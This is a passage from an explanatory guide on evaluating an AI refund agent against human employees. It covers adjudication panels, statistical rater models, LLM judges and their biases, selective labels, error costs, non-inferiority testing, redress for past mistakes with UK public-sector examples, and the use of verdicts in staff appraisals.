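Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tested whether discussion makes verdicts more reproducible. Two separate panels of three radiologists each reviewed 1,100 chest X-rays, then discussed disagreements anonymously online within their own panel. The table shows agreement between the panels as Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa on which 1 is perfect:

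| Finding | One reader from each panel | Majority votes | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fracture** | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| **Fluid in the lungs** | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| **Cloudy area in the lung** | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| **Nodule** | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion worked well for fractures because once one reader had pointed out a fracture, the others usually accepted it. Counting a fracture as present if any of the three readers had reported it worked just as well (0.75), without any discussion. Nodules involved more judgement, and discussion didn't help. On one X-ray that might have shown a collapsed lung, the two panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion.

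If one adjudicator notices a "final sale" mark that the others missed, it makes sense to let that adjudicator point it out, as with a missed fracture. Whether a jacket shows "reasonable wear" is more a matter of judgment, as with a nodule, and a panel's consensus may depend on who was on it. Each adjudicator's separate verdict is still worth keeping alongside the consensus, because the separate verdicts show how often the panel was split, as the adjudicators at Cedars-Sinai often were.

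### Estimating the right answer statistically

A majority vote gives a careful adjudicator and a careless one equal weight. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is, even when nobody knows the right answers.

One method for estimating adjudicators' accuracy starts by treating the majority verdict on each ticket as provisionally correct, and uses those verdicts to estimate how often each adjudicator makes each kind of error. It then recalculates the probability that each possible verdict on a ticket is correct, giving more weight to the adjudicators who seem more accurate. It uses these probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats both steps until the figures stop changing significantly.

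Suppose the method estimates that Ana is right on 95% of tickets and Ben and Carl on 70% each. Ana would grant a refund, and Ben and Carl would refuse it. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each adjudicator is equally accurate on both, the odds that Ana is right are

(0.95 / 0.05) / (0.70 / 0.30)² = 19 / 5.44 ≈ 3.5.

Ana therefore has about a 78% chance of being right, despite losing the vote.

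Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the adjudicators' errors are independent given the right answer. If Ben and Carl share the photograph habit, their two refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The method may also treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy and lower its estimate of Ana's accuracy because she correctly granted the claims. Her vote will then count for less on every other ticket.

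More calculation can't easily remove the assumption that the adjudicators' errors are unrelated. Three adjudicators giving yes/no verdicts can produce only eight combinations, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The basic model already has seven unknowns: the share of valid claims and two error rates for each adjudicator. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* explains, for three medical test results, that a model that also estimates how the errors are related has no unique solution without further assumptions.

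Other corrections have the same weakness. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated several methods of adjusting for a fallible reference, and all performed poorly when the reference's errors were correlated with the test's. Seeded cases are more useful here because their answers don't depend on the adjudicators' votes.

### Language models as adjudicators

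An LLM judge could rule on all 120 disagreements quickly and cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents to have Claude Opus 4.7 grade a proof, and less than a fifth of a cent to have a small open model do it.

Grayzel had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 proofs that human experts had already graded, and passed a proof only if all three models did. The result differed from the human's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, then regraded 40 of these without seeing any earlier grades:

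| Dispute | All disputes | Regraded | GPT-5.5 sided with the human | GPT-5.5 sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models passed, human failed** | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| **Models failed, human passed** | 76 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| **Total** | 121 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The human won 55% of the sampled disputes, but the sample contained too many disputes of the first kind. Weighting each kind by its actual number of disputes reduces the human's share of wins to about 52%. With only 40 verdicts, this is too close to even to show which side wins more often.

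Some of the disputes also came from the scoring system. The human graders could give any score from 0 to 7, with 6 as the pass mark, but the models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. In 32 of the 45 cases where only the models passed the proof, the human had given it a 4 or 5. In many other cases, GPT-5.5's verdict depended on a technical convention, such as whether a proof may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. A newer model might find more mathematical errors, but someone would still have to settle the convention.

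Using several models may add less reliability than one would expect from the number of votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people.

Kohli estimated the number of effectively independent votes as

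n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote at 72.0%.

By the same measure, panels of people were about twice as independent. But people had supplied the answer key, and many items were ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as model errors may have been reasonable readings. The models were also at least a generation behind today's best.

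A panel can still be worthwhile. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with a panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. It estimated that the panel was worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge. In Kohli's tests, however, the best individual judge roughly matched or beat the panel. *SynthAVE* also found that errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from another developer helps more than adding a new prompt for the same model.

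In a dispute between an agent and an employee, the greater danger is that the judge is prone to the same mistakes as the agent. If it repeated the agent's mistake on 18 of the employee's 36 wins, the score would go from 54–36 to 72–18 in the agent's favor. A panel of similar models could all make the same mistakes and reach that result unanimously.

LLM judges may also prefer the way the agent writes. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between two products, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models usually chose the one described by a model, whereas people more often preferred the human description. With summaries of scientific papers, people also tended to prefer GPT-4's version, so the models may have been responding partly to better writing in that test.

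Models seem to prefer model-written text in general rather than their own in particular. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the later version of that experiment. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. A model was only 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose its own text than its general preferences would predict, a difference that could be due to chance. Żatuchin's company measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public.

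The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a product differs from applying a refund policy. Other studies that Żatuchin reviews found that judges favour models from their own family by roughly 3 to 12 points. Another found that strong judges' apparent preference for their own answers on checkable tasks was mostly justified, because those answers were right.

Using another developer's model as the judge may therefore reduce the bias without removing it. The shop can also rewrite both answers in one style, as it would for human adjudicators. This removed a third to a half of self-preference in one study that Żatuchin cites. Finally, the shop can show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and treat it as undecided if its choice changes.

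An LLM judge is safest when used to find false mismatches or point the adjudicator to a relevant clause. Before relying on its verdicts, the shop should test it on tickets that people have carefully settled, including many on which the agent was wrong. Otherwise, the judge could score well overall but still tend to approve the agent's mistakes.

### Appeals, reopened tickets and chargebacks

Later events sometimes show that an adjudicator was wrong. A customer may reopen a ticket with proof of delivery, win an appeal, or ask the bank to reverse the card payment (a chargeback). But these events reveal only some of the mistakes.

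Appeals can leave most of an adjudicator's decisions untested, as American health insurance shows. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals, at least in part, which is about 9.3% of all refusals. Nobody tested the other 88.5%. If every refusal had been appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 9.3%, if all the untested refusals had been upheld, to 97.8%, if none had. People probably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, so the share should be well below 80.7%, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

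A reversal may also reflect new evidence rather than a mistake in the original decision. A chargeback may succeed because the shop missed a deadline for sending documents. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) notes more generally that a good decision can turn out badly because of things the decision-maker couldn't know or control. The shop should find out why a decision failed before marking the adjudicator wrong.

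### Outcomes that nobody sees

A shadow comparison creates a further difficulty because only the employee's decision reaches the customer. In the refund example, the employee paid less than the agent would have on 55 tickets. Those customers may complain, and a successful complaint shows that the employee paid too little. The employee paid more than the agent would have on 65 tickets, so those customers have no reason to complain, and the shop never learns whether the agent's smaller payment would have led to a justified complaint.

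Counting successful complaints is unfair to the employees because the agent can't receive any. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a human decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the examples of a lender, who sees repayment only from people who received a loan, and a judge, who sees reoffending before trial only from defendants who were released. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people are trying to improve.

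The NHS study largely avoided this problem because cancers could be found whether or not the arbitrators recalled the woman. The best office equivalents are facts that don't depend on the refund decision, such as a courier's finding on whether a parcel arrived. The shop would need to request a courier investigation for a random sample of disputed tickets, including those where the customer was happy.

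When no such fact exists, a common statistical remedy is to give extra weight to similar cases where the outcome is known. This works only if each kind of case had some chance of being decided either way. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition fails when experts always decide a kind of case the same way. If every employee refuses damage claims without a photograph, the shop has no granted claims of that kind to learn from.

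Unrecorded information causes another problem. Suppose employees grant these claims only when the customer sounds truthful on the phone. Those customers may be more honest than the ones who were refused, even if their tickets look identical. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can then give only a range of possible results without further assumptions. Another option is to ask experts what would have happened, as in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), but this again relies on an adjudicator who can be wrong.

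The shop could get direct evidence by tossing a coin on some low-value disputes to choose between carrying out the agent's decision and the employee's. Customers could then complain about either party's decisions. Those tickets would no longer be part of a shadow comparison, and some customers would receive less than an employee would have paid them. The shop would have to give customers an easy way to appeal, but it would still learn little about those who didn't.

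## What should follow from a verdict?

After the refund shop's adjudicators rule on a ticket, someone may need to put things right for the customer or stop the mistake from happening again. The shop carried out only the employees' decisions, so the agent's errors harmed nobody, but an employee's error may have cost a customer money.

| Verdict | For this customer | For future tickets |
|---|---|---|
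| **Only the employee was right** | Nothing | Repair the agent |
| **Only the agent was right** | Reopen the case if the customer lost out | Show the employee the mistake, and check whether colleagues make it too |
| **Neither was right** | Reopen the case if the customer lost out | Repair the agent and give the employee feedback |
| **Both were acceptable because the policy leaves a choice** | Nothing | Accept either answer when scoring |
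| **Both were acceptable because the rule is unclear** | Check whether similar customers got different answers | Ask the policy's owner to rewrite the rule |
| **One party lacked a fact** | Reopen the case if it was the employee | Supply the missing record, or keep such tickets away from the agent |
| **False mismatch** | Nothing | Fix the matching and recount |
| **Cannot tell** | Look for the missing evidence if the sum is large | Start recording that evidence |

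The shop needs to know what caused a mistake before fixing it. Suppose the agent refused a valid damage claim because it couldn't see the notes of a phone call. If its developers make it more generous with damage claims instead of giving it access to call notes, it will start paying invalid claims.

The developers should also test each repair on new tickets. If they write an instruction for each of the agent's 42 known errors (36 on tickets the employees got right and 6 on tickets both got wrong), the agent will probably get those 42 tickets right next time, but that shows little about how it will handle the next 1,000. Rerunning the old tickets is still worthwhile because it can reveal that a repair broke something that used to work.

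### Rescoring everyone

The adjudicators' verdicts become the shop's corrected reference standard. The shop then has to rescore everyone who decided those tickets against it, including earlier versions of the agent.

Suppose an earlier version matched the employees on 900 of the same 1,000 tickets, so it seemed better than the current version, which matched them on 880. The adjudicators have since found the employees wrong on 60 tickets, and the earlier version made the same mistake on 50 of them. It differed from the employees on 100 tickets, and its decision was right or acceptable on 20 of those.

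| | Score against the employees' answers | Score against the corrected answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | 100% | 94.0% |
| **Earlier version** | 90% | 87.0% |
| **Current version** | 88% | 95.8% |

The correction reverses the ranking of the two versions. If the shop had corrected only the current version's score, it would have compared 95.8% with 90% and underestimated the improvement by 3 points.

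Rescoring the earlier version requires some extra verdicts, because that version disagreed with the employees on tickets where the current version agreed with them. Those verdicts can also reveal mistakes that the current version shares with the employees, which would lower both scores.

Software can do part of the rescoring. The tool in Databricks' *Backfill historical traces with scorers* applies an updated scorer to old records, but it covers only the last seven days unless the user sets a start or end date. A user who overlooked this would get a chart with the last week scored by the new standard and earlier weeks by the old one, and could mistake a jump in the final week for progress.

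Rerunning an agent on old tickets also requires the information it had at the time. tianpan.co's *The Agent Backfill Problem* (2026), a blog post about replacing one model with another, recommends saving that information word for word because documents and customer accounts change. If the shop has rewritten a rule, it should keep two answers for each affected ticket, one under the old wording for judging past decisions and one under the new wording for testing future agents.

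### What the mistakes cost

Suppose that, on the tickets that only one party got right, the agent's mistakes and the employees' differ in cost:

| | Mistakes | Average cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | 36 | £90 | £3,240 |
| **Employees** | 54 | £40 | £2,160 |

The agent is right more often than the human, but its mistakes cost £1,080 more per 1,000 tickets. The two totals would be equal if the agent's mistakes cost £60 each. Mistakes that both made in the same way don't affect the difference, but the shop should include the six tickets on which they made different mistakes.

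These costs have to include the customers' losses. If the shop counted only its own money, wrongly refusing a £90 refund would look like a gain of £90. The agent may save more than £1.08 a ticket in staff time, which would leave the shop better off overall. But the shop would keep the savings while customers bore some of the losses, so whoever approves the launch should see the two amounts separately.

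An average can also hide one very expensive mistake. If 35 of the agent's errors cost £40 each and one cost £1,840, the total would still be £3,240. The shop could then solve most of the problem by leaving large refunds to employees. If all 36 errors cost £90 each, that wouldn't help.

### How much worse is acceptable?

An agent that is faster or cheaper may be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. A non-inferiority margin is the largest shortfall in accuracy that a company will accept. The agent passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its lead over the employees lies above that shortfall. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the interval has to stay above −2:

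| Tickets | Only agent right – only employee right | Agent's lead, in points | 95% interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1,000** | 54–36 | +1.8 | −0.1 to 3.7 | Yes |
| **200** | 11–7 | +2.0 | −2.1 to 6.1 | No |
| **10,000** | 400–500 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | Yes |

The agent in the 200-ticket trial has the largest lead but fails, because 200 tickets are too few to rule out a shortfall of more than 2 points. The agent in the 10,000-ticket trial passes, although it is almost certainly less accurate than the employees. Whether that is acceptable depends on the margin, so the company should set the margin before seeing any results. On 100,000 tickets a year, a 2-point margin allows up to 2,000 extra wrong decisions.

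Careless adjudication makes this test easier to pass, because random errors shrink the measured gap. If the agent is really 3 points behind and the adjudicator is wrong on 20% of the decisive tickets, the agent will appear only 1.8 points behind.

A company can also set a fixed pass mark. *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI on liver scans from 10,333 patients. The study measured how well the AI separated malignant cases from others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To pass, the AI needed a score whose confidence interval lay entirely above 0.900. It scored 0.952, with an interval of 0.942 to 0.961. This shows that the AI met a high standard, but not whether it was as accurate as the radiologists. A shop that has promised customers 95% accuracy needs a fixed mark as well as a comparison with its employees.

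### A separate limit on severe errors

Some mistakes are too serious for small successes to offset. If an agent sends a customer's new address to a violent former partner, getting 54 refunds right doesn't make up for it. The shop should list such mistakes before the comparison starts and set a separate limit on them, which the agent must meet whatever its overall accuracy.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If an agent makes no severe errors in 1,000 tickets, its true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate about 5% of runs of 1,000 tickets would have none (0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05). To support a limit of one in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,000 tickets without a severe error. It would also have to check the tickets where the agent and the employee agreed, since both may have made the same severe error.

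Few ordinary tickets give the agent a chance to make such a mistake, so the shop should add old or invented tickets that do. It can also build some limits into the software, such as requiring an employee to approve any payment above £500.

### Correcting past decisions

Among the tickets that only the agent got right, it would have paid more than the employee did on 18 and less on 36. The shop should pay the 18 customers what they are owed. Asking the other 36 for money back is harder to justify, since they did nothing wrong and may have spent it.

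Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has had to undo demands of this sort. Carer's Allowance is a benefit for people who spend at least 35 hours a week looking after someone, and they lose it if they earn too much. From 2015 to 2025, DWP's guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not accurately reflect the law, and carers built up debts without realising they had broken the rules. In April 2026, DWP's *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* announced a review of more than 200,000 cases. DWP expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, mostly by using records it already holds.

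A letter published by UK Parliament criticises DWP for not telling carers that it would keep demanding repayments while they waited for the review. An organisation that finds a faulty rule should stop collecting money under it straight away, even if working out who is owed what takes months.

The shop also has to decide how far to search for similar mistakes. If an employee overlooked one "final sale" mark, correcting that ticket is probably enough. If the whole department has been refusing damage claims without a photograph, the shop needs to find every such refusal since the habit began. The control sample suggests that about 18 more shared mistakes remain among the 792 agreements that nobody reviewed, which is another reason to search.

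DWP ran a search of this kind for State Pensions. Staff had failed to create or act on prompts in its computer system that should have raised people's pensions, according to a letter from the minister Baroness Sherlock. Some of the errors dated back to the 1980s. DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025) gives the results:

| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Share underpaid | Average arrears |
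|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Married** | 321,439 | 47,004 | 15% | £5,553 |
| **Widowed** | 465,316 | 50,261 | 11% | £11,725 |
| **Over 80** | 90,753 | 33,683 | 37% | £2,203 |

Mistakes were most common among people over 80, but widowed people were owed far more on average, so reviewing their cases recovered the most money. Each review recovered about £1,040, compared with £750 to £790 in the other groups. A department with limited time should consider how much a person is likely to be owed as well as how likely a mistake is. Delay can also prevent repayment, because some of the people DWP had underpaid had died, and it could not find an estate to pay.

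Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that some motor insurers had automatically deducted money for assumed earlier damage when they paid out on stolen or written-off cars. It estimates that 270,000 motorists will receive £200 million in compensation, and the insurers are contacting them directly. One insurer, Direct Line Group, had to review five years of claims. An agent tuned on those claims would probably have learned to make the same deductions, and a shadow comparison would have recorded the matching deductions as agreements.

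In *Good and Poor Practice on identifying and rectifying harm* (2026), the FCA says it expects financial firms to look for harm without waiting for complaints, and to ask what caused it, how long it has gone on and how many customers it affected. Firms don't always need to search old cases. One firm traced a surge in complaints to a system change that had briefly locked customers out of their accounts. It took no further action because the lockout had caused no tangible harm, and the FCA cites this as good practice.

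Under the FCA's complaints rules, firms must also consider whether the same cause affects products that nobody has complained about. A refund shop isn't bound by these rules, but an insurer testing a claims agent in Britain would be. However, the law firm TLT notes that, in an FCA review, it was not always evident that firms acted after identifying harm.

### What a search costs in radiology

Hospitals have used AI to check old scans for findings that radiologists missed. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, 2024), software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals with the radiologists' reports and flagged 5,289 discrepancies. A radiologist employed by the software's maker picked out 47 that seemed to matter, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35.

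Only one flag in 151 led to a confirmed miss, but the first radiologist reviewed all the flags in less than five hours, at about three seconds each. That is little time to spend for 35 findings, one of which was a metastasis of ovarian cancer. At that speed, though, the radiologist may have dismissed some real misses, and nobody checked the rejected flags. Even a small yield can matter. Cipriano (2026), in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection*, reports that AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays identified 209 undiagnosed lung cancers, about one in 2,400.

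*A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* (Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues, 2023) reports a higher yield at an NHS trust in England, where reviewers confirmed 63 of 330 flags. The reviewers didn't know who the patients were or which radiologist had written each report. One scientist kept a key linking the records to the patients, so that the trust could notify a patient's doctors of a significant miss. An organization that removes names for a blind review needs a similar key to correct the mistakes it finds.

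Finding the mistake while the case is open is better still. In Zhang and colleagues' liver trial (China Medical University, *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*), radiologists and the AI read each scan separately, and a senior radiologist or a panel settled any differences. This revealed 51 overlooked lesions, 15 of them malignant, and led to 37 amended reports.

Scheduling provides an example closer to office work. *AI Fixes Mistimed NHS Colonoscopy Follow-Ups* (Yesil, 2026) describes a system in which language models extract facts from hospital reports and fixed rules calculate when each patient should return. In an audit of 127 patients, the system did better than routine scheduling, mainly by catching patients who would have come back too late. If such a patient isn't yet due, the hospital only has to change the date.

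### Telling the people affected

A customer who should have received a refund needs a plain explanation, the money and a way to appeal if the amount still seems wrong. In healthcare, the law can require an explanation. *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* (2025) sets out when breast-screening services in England must follow the duty of candour for interval cancers, which appear between screenings.

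Telling people too early can also do harm. In *Worthwhile or Not* (2025), an AI found 63 possible aneurysms, or bulging arteries, that the original reports on routine brain scans had not mentioned. Expert readers thought 34 of them were unlikely to be aneurysms. A letter to every patient the AI had flagged would have frightened many of them for nothing, so a person should confirm that there was a mistake before anyone contacts the customer.

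For the same reason, the agent shouldn't reopen old tickets and send out payments by itself. It can list the decisions it would have made differently, but some of the affected customers may already have received a goodwill payment or won a chargeback. As tianpan.co recommends, the company should name someone in advance to decide which past decisions to reopen. Otherwise the list may go unreviewed because the engineers, lawyers and managers each assume another department is handling it.

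### Should verdicts count in appraisals?

Employers have good reasons to want to use the verdicts. If someone keeps overlooking "final sale" marks, the shop loses money, and a manager who knows about it can't reasonably ignore it. A blind adjudicator's ruling is also fairer evidence than a supervisor's general impression, and it may clear an employee whom the supervisor wrongly blamed.

Employees can reply that the comparison was designed to test the agent and is a poor measure of any one person. Suppose ten equally careful employees each handled 100 of the tickets and made six mistakes on average. The worst would typically make about ten mistakes and the best two or three, so a manager's ranking of them would mostly reflect luck.

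The choice of tickets is also unfair to individuals, because adjudicators mainly see cases where the agent disagreed. If two employees make six mistakes each, and the agent makes four of the same mistakes as the first employee but none of the second's, the disagreements will show two mistakes for the first and six for the second.

Hindsight can make a reasonable decision look careless. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* classed 31% of interval cancers in a Swiss programme as potentially missed at the previous screening. It adds that this share depends heavily on the review method, including whether the reviewers are blinded or fully informed. An employee should therefore be able to respond to a verdict before anyone records their decision as a mistake. The response may also reveal something the adjudicator didn't know about, such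 as a phone call or a courier problem.

Using verdicts in appraisals would probably change how employees work during the comparison. They might refuse every request outside the letter of the policy, pass difficult tickets to colleagues, or copy the agent's draft if they can see it. The shop would then be comparing the agent with unusually cautious employees, and would learn less about how they normally decide. Employees would also have less reason to admit a mistake or explain an unwritten rule.

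Some office workers already distrust these systems. On Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers, 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, TechSpot reports. That was the highest rate of any occupation in the analysis. In WIRED's *You Know Who Really Hates AI* (2026), an adjuster in Alabama says that adjusters feel AI is replacing them. The insurer State Farm replies that it wants to give staff better tools so they can spend more time helping customers. People who post reviews may be unhappier than their colleagues, and neither article includes data on how candid adjusters are during a shadow comparison. But an adjuster who expects to lose a job to the agent has a reason not to help improve it.

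### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart apply to verdicts that can be linked to an employee. The employer needs a lawful reason to collect them, must tell employees what they are for, and can't freely reuse them for an incompatible purpose. A company that says it is collecting verdicts to test an agent may therefore break the law if it later uses them to decide bonuses. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis for collecting verdicts, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer.

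Employees can usually ask to see such records. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. An adjudicator's comments on an employee's decision are very similar. The EU's AI Act treats systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. Deciding refunds doesn't put an agent in that category, but the agent could fall into it if the employer uses its disagreements with staff to rate them.

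Employment law differs more between countries. In Britain, before dismissing someone for poor performance, an employer generally has to explain the problem and give the employee a chance to respond and improve. German works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff. Private employers in the United States usually have more freedom, unless a union contract limits it.

A reasonable compromise is to use the verdicts for private feedback and for training the whole team, but not for pay, ranking or discipline. The shop can make an exception for suspected fraud or serious danger to customers if it tells employees about this before the comparison starts. If the verdicts suggest that one person is struggling, the manager can check the quality of a new random sample of that person's tickets, under the same rules as for everyone else.

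Employees are more likely to believe this promise if their managers can't easily break it. Someone outside the department can hold the key that links verdicts to names, use it to send each person their own feedback, and delete it once the shop has corrected the customers' cases.
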